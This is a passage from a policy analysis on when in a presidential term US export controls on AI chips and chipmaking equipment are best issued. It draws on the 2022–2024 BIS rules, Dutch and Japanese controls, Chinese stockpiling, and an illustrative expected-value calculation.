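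New generations of AI chips arrive every year or two, so a threshold that stayed in law for 16 years would outlast at least eight of them. The Match Act's risk is closer to what happened with satellites, because toolmakers in Europe and Japan could also remove American parts from their machines, which would remove some of the legal basis for controlling them. This would be harder for toolmakers than it was for satellite makers if American suppliers have no close rivals for those parts.

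Congress can reduce these risks without leaving a control entirely to the president. When it limited computer exports in the same period, it let the president raise the speed threshold after notifying Congress and completing a waiting period. Clinton and Bush both did so as ordinary computers improved. The satellite law had no such procedure, so its rules stayed the same until Congress passed another act.

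## When in a presidential term is a chip control best issued?

A president who wants a chip control to last does best to issue it in the first half of the term. Officials then have time to correct mistakes, persuade allied governments to adopt similar rules and get companies used to complying before a successor arrives. The Biden administration issued its October 2022 controls 27 months before the handover, and the Trump administration kept most of them. A control issued after a lost election can also survive, but its value then depends almost entirely on the successor, who may not want it.

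### The controls of October 2022

The Biden administration's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), released on 7 October, required licenses to send China the most powerful AI chips and computers containing them. It also restricted certain machines for making advanced chips, supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and some of the help Americans could give those factories. Foreign companies make most AI chips, so the rule extended US jurisdiction to chips they produced with American technology.

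The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consulted its industry advisory committees before issuing the rule, but not the public. It later explained that it knew the rule might have unintended effects and had issued it as an interim final rule so that it could make corrections. One entry on the control list covered machines that fill a chip's tiny wiring with tungsten. A commenter pointed out that chipmakers had used such machines for more than 20 years to make much older kinds of chip, so the word "tungsten" looked like a mistake. Another commenter pointed out that the list omitted a plating method that could do the same job as a controlled one. BIS fixed both entries a year later.

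Many companies also complained that the United States had acted alone. They cited Congress's stated preference for controls that several countries adopt together, and warned that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that it was still seeking agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate such controls, but said the danger was too urgent to wait.

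BIS revised the controls four times by the end of 2024.

| Date of release | Main change | Time left before the handover |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Original controls on China | 27 months |
| January 2023 | Extension to Macau | 24 months |
| October 2023 | Simpler chip thresholds, more chipmaking tools, and licenses for chips going to more countries, chiefly in the Middle East and Central Asia | 15 months |
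| April 2024 | Corrections to the October 2023 rules | 9 months |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and many more tools | 7 weeks |

In December 2024, the month before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security had not yet answered the comments on its October 2023 rules. Trump's appointees therefore inherited interim rules, which they could have rewritten on the pretext of responding to those comments.

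The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the core controls of 2022 and 2023, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had expected in May 2025. In November 2026 A&O Shearman still described direct exports of advanced chips to China as generally restricted. The main exception is the H200, which BIS moved to case-by-case review a year into Trump's second term.

By January 2025 the 2022 controls also had results that a repeal would have thrown away. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that SMIC had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of silicon wafers a month with its 7-nanometre technology but was stuck in the low tens of thousands. The paper also lists failures, including that SMIC had begun making 7-nanometre chips before the controls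 started and that BIS had set the original thresholds for AI chips badly.

Repealing these controls would have immediately allowed sales of the most powerful chips to China. Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule was a much easier decision because it happened two days before the compliance date and changed almost nothing for exporters.

### How long allies take

American controls on chipmaking equipment work poorly alone because Chinese factories can buy tools from Japan and the Netherlands. Japan announced its restrictions on 23 May 2023, according to Global Trade Alert's *Netherlands*, a timeline of trade measures. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September 2023, almost 11 months after the American ones.

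These measures only partly matched the American controls. In the summer of 2024, the Biden administration pressed for more and threatened to regulate foreign toolmakers' sales to China directly, which both governments considered an overreach. By late November, they had shown little interest in aligning with Biden before Trump returned (Hawkins, 2024, *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals*). They had good reason to wait, because a government that restricts its own companies at the end of an American presidency takes the losses without knowing whether the next president will keep the American side of the agreement.

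A control issued late in a term can still lead an ally to tighten its own controls if it offers something in return. BIS's December 2024 rule exempted tools from countries with equivalent controls. The next month the Dutch government widened its control list, and *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* in Tom's Hardware reported that the new measures closely followed American policy. One apparent motive was to have ASML apply for licenses in The Hague rather than Washington.

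### The case for waiting

Officials know more at the end of a term than at the beginning, but they can learn how companies evade a control only after issuing it. Industry sources told CSIS that by late 2024 SMIC, Huawei and other Chinese firms were using shell companies to keep buying American equipment. BIS responded in December with eight new warning signs that exporters must check for, and CSIS found it disheartening that this had taken two years. If BIS had waited to issue its controls, it would have learned something about chips and markets but very little about shell companies, so it learned more by issuing early and revising.

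Acting late may also hurt a president less politically, since an outgoing president no longer needs votes or campaign money. But lobbying still worked after the 2024 election. American toolmakers had argued for months against restricting six Chinese suppliers to Huawei, and Hawkins reported that officials had decided to list only some of them. The officials left out ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which was trying to develop memory for AI chips. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report that Japan had also argued against listing CXMT.

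A briefing and a good draft would give a new president nearly the same choice as a late rule with a long compliance period, without making companies around the world prepare for a rule that might never apply. Some people would favor the late rule because they think the new president ought to decide, and it lets the new president keep, change or drop a finished text. Biden's officials presented this as a merit of the AI Diffusion Rule.

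Issuing a control in the months just before an election is awkward because officials don't know who will inherit it. Such a control can still last. In August 2020, 11 weeks before losing the election, the first Trump administration tightened its restrictions on foreign factories that made chips for Huawei with American equipment, and Biden kept them. But officials seem more often to wait until after the election. Carter's aides delayed his order on banned products until after the 1980 vote, and the memory chip control that the press expected in July 2024 came out in December. A rule published in the last three months before the vote also tends to fall within the period that lets the next Congress review it, so it is in force a little longer than a post-election rule but is no safer from cancellation.

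### A simple calculation

A formula can show how much depends on the date and how much on the successor. The numbers here are invented, and their units are arbitrary. Say a control is worth V for each year it is in force and costs C to introduce. It runs for t years before the handover. With probability p the next president keeps it, and it then runs for T more years. Its expected value is:

V × (t + pT) − C

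Take V = 10, C = 15 and T = 4, a full presidential term. A control issued three years before the handover, with an 80% chance of survival, is worth:

10 × (3 + 0.8 × 4) − 15 = 47

A control issued on the last day, with a 30% chance of survival, is worth:

10 × (0 + 0.3 × 4) − 15 = −3

The last-day control breaks even when 40p = 15, or p = 0.375. The early control yields 30 before the handover, twice its cost, so it would be worth issuing even if the successor were certain to repeal it on the first day.

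The early control is ahead by 50, of which 30 comes from its three extra years and 20 from its better chance of survival. The 20 is doubtful, because the comparison of Biden-era rules did not show that early compliance helps a control survive. If both controls have a 30% chance of surviving, the early one is still worth 27.

An October rule can be treated the same way. Suppose the president's party has an even chance of winning, and that its own candidate would keep the control with probability 0.9 and the opponent with probability 0.3. The average is 0.6, and t is about a quarter of a year:

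10 × (0.25 + 0.6 × 4) − 15 = 11.5

If the officials wait for the election result, they can abandon the control after a defeat and issue it after a victory, when it is worth 10 × (0.9 × 4) − 15 = 21. Victory has a 50% chance, so waiting is worth 10.5 on average. The choice between October and December is close, but October is slightly better because the three extra months in force are worth more than being able to abandon the control after a defeat.

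### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission may be that C is not a single payment. Companies bear much of it, and mostly when they have to comply. Split the 15 into 5 for writing the rule and 10 for complying with it, and assume that companies spend the 10 only if the next president keeps the control. The last-day control is then worth:

12 − 5 − (0.3 × 10) = 4

A late rule with a distant compliance date breaks even if its chance of surviving is only about 17%. This is the best argument for issuing one, though companies still spend something on preparing and lobbying before that date.

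A second correction lowers the estimated value of late rules. A successor who would keep the control might well have issued a similar one anyway, so the outgoing administration should count only the difference its rule makes. If the new president had a 20% chance of issuing the same control unprompted, a last-day rule with a 30% chance of survival would raise the chance of the control being in force by only 10 percentage points.

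The formula also treats a control's survival as all or nothing, but a president can weaken a control by keeping the license requirement and approving more licenses. V will not stay at 10, because it falls as Chinese companies learn to make substitutes and rises if allies join.

Controls can also have effects after their repeal. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) describes research finding that American importers hit by the 2018–19 tariffs took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Companies that have paid to switch may not switch back when the tariffs end. Export controls may work similarly, though not always as officials wanted. For example, a Chinese company that has moved its software to Huawei's chips may not return to NVIDIA.

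### What buyers do when they see a control coming

Chinese companies have repeatedly stockpiled when they expected controls. CSIS reports that Huawei built up several years' supply of critical American chips before the 2020 restrictions, and regards stockpiling as the usual first response.

Memory for AI chips is the clearest case of Chinese firms buying ahead of a control. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reports, citing three sources, that Huawei, Baidu and Chinese start-ups had been buying more of this memory from Samsung since early 2024 because they expected American restrictions. One source estimated that China provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of the year. Exporters did not have to comply with the control until 31 December. CXMT had started buying equipment to make such memory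 itself in February, shortly after American commentators suggested that the memory would be a logical next target.

Chinese purchases of chipmaking tools also jumped in 2023, when Dutch controls were due in September and new American ones in November. From January to July, Chinese imports of Dutch chip-printing machines rose 64.8% to $2.58 billion, more than ASML had expected to sell to China in the whole year (Shen 2023, *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged*). From July to September, total imports of chipmaking equipment rose 93% to $8.7 billion, according to a Nikkei analysis (JW Insights, *China's import of chipmaking equipment surge 93% despite curbs*). In October they reached $4.3 billion, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier (Cao 2023, *China sees surge in value of semiconductor manufacturing equipment orders*). The total for the year was $27.4 billion,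 up 46% (Hsiao, *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*).

These figures overstate the reaction to the announcements. ASML needed about 18 months to fill an order in 2023, according to an analyst quoted in TechNode's *China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023). Machines that arrived at the end of 2023 would therefore have been ordered in mid-2022, before the first American controls. Buyers may have asked for earlier delivery or guessed in 2022 that controls were coming, but customs data don't show which. ASML could also ship under existing licenses until the end of 2023, four months after the Dutch rule took effect.

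A stockpile weakens a late control more than an early one. If buyers hold a year's supply, the hypothetical last-day control does nothing in its first year, and the chance of survival it needs to break even rises from 0.375 to 0.5. With three years' supply it could not break even, because only one useful year would be left in the successor's term. Three years is realistic, since the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+.

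How much warning buyers get depends mainly on how long departments argue and how much leaks, both of which can be a problem in any year of a term. But if officials issue a rule late in a term and set the compliance date after the inauguration so that the new president can decide on it, buyers get several more months to order.

A long warning should weaken controls on services less than controls on goods, because services are hard to stockpile. IO+ reports that Chinese factories' output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, however many machines they had bought. Similarly, a Chinese company that rents computing power can train more models before the remote access rule applies to its existing supplier in February 2027, but it can't save computing time for 2028.

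### A Dutch control and a fallen cabinet

The Dutch government told parliament on 8 March 2023 that it would restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment. It published the order on 30 June, to take effect on 1 September, and the minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the interval would give companies time to adapt (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). A week after publication, the cabinet collapsed over asylum policy, and the king asked the ministers to stay on as caretakers (Government of the Netherlands, *Prime Minister Rutte tenders government's resignation*, 2023).

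Two constitutional lawyers explain in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The cabinet has fallen but will continue to govern* that a caretaker cabinet is essentially waiting for its replacement. Parliament can also declare a subject "controversial", which leaves it for the next cabinet. If the order had still been a draft, it might have been delayed a year. But the ministers had already published it, so it took effect on time without further action from them.

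The next cabinet took office in July 2024. On 6 September its trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced that more types of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines would need a license from the following day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). Exporters had one day's notice, compared with the two months Schreinemacher had given them. Klever widened the order again in January 2025, with effect from 1 April, but the older rules continued to apply to licenses already granted, according to Staatscourant (2025), the Dutch official gazette.

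By June 2026 another cabinet was in office. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington lobbying against the Match Act, but the existing Dutch controls were still in place. He said the Netherlands wanted to keep sensitive technology from causing harm, but that this had to happen voluntarily (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*).

The Dutch control has therefore outlasted two changes of government, although ministers published it only a week before the first cabinet fell. That is some evidence that a late date does not prevent a control from lasting. The parallel with a presidential term is imperfect, because the date of a Dutch cabinet's collapse is not known in advance, and the order was not an attempt to commit a known successor. Successive cabinets also faced the same American pressure. If one of them had dropped the order, Washington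 could have claimed the power to license ASML's sales itself, so even a minister who disliked the controls had a reason to keep the order.

### Dates before January 2029

The Constitution bars President Trump from a third term, so a new president will take office on 20 January 2029. The table shows the acts that Congress may pass in December 2026 as part of the defence bill.

| Date | What happens |
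|---|---|
| December 2026 | Xi Jinping is due in the United States for the G20 summit |
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress takes office, and any chip bill that has not passed dies |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce with China ends, and the Affiliates Rule returns unless BIS extends its suspension |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments close on the remote access rule |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of its export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony ends, unless Beijing extends it |
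| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving restricted companies need a license |
| May to August 2027 | Deadlines for talks with allies under the Match Act, if Trump signs it in late December 2026 |
| Late June 2028 | The AI Overwatch Act's ban could lapse, if it lasts the minimum 18 months |
| Around August 2028 | Rules start to fall within reach of the next Congress's fast-track review, if the calendar resembles that of 2024 |
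| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election |
| 21 November 2028 | Last day to publish a major rule that has to wait 60 days before taking effect |
| 3 January 2029 | The next Congress takes office |
| 20 January 2029 | The new president takes office |

The remote access rule took effect 26 months before that inauguration, almost the same lead time as the October 2022 controls had. That gives BIS time to answer the comments and publish at least one revision, and allied governments time to decide whether to copy the rule.

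There is less time for a control that nobody has started drafting. The AI Diffusion Rule took about a year to write, and the Dutch controls came almost 11 months after the American ones. At that pace, an administration would have to begin drafting a new control by late February 2027 and publish it by late February 2028 for the control and its allied counterpart to be in force by the next handover.
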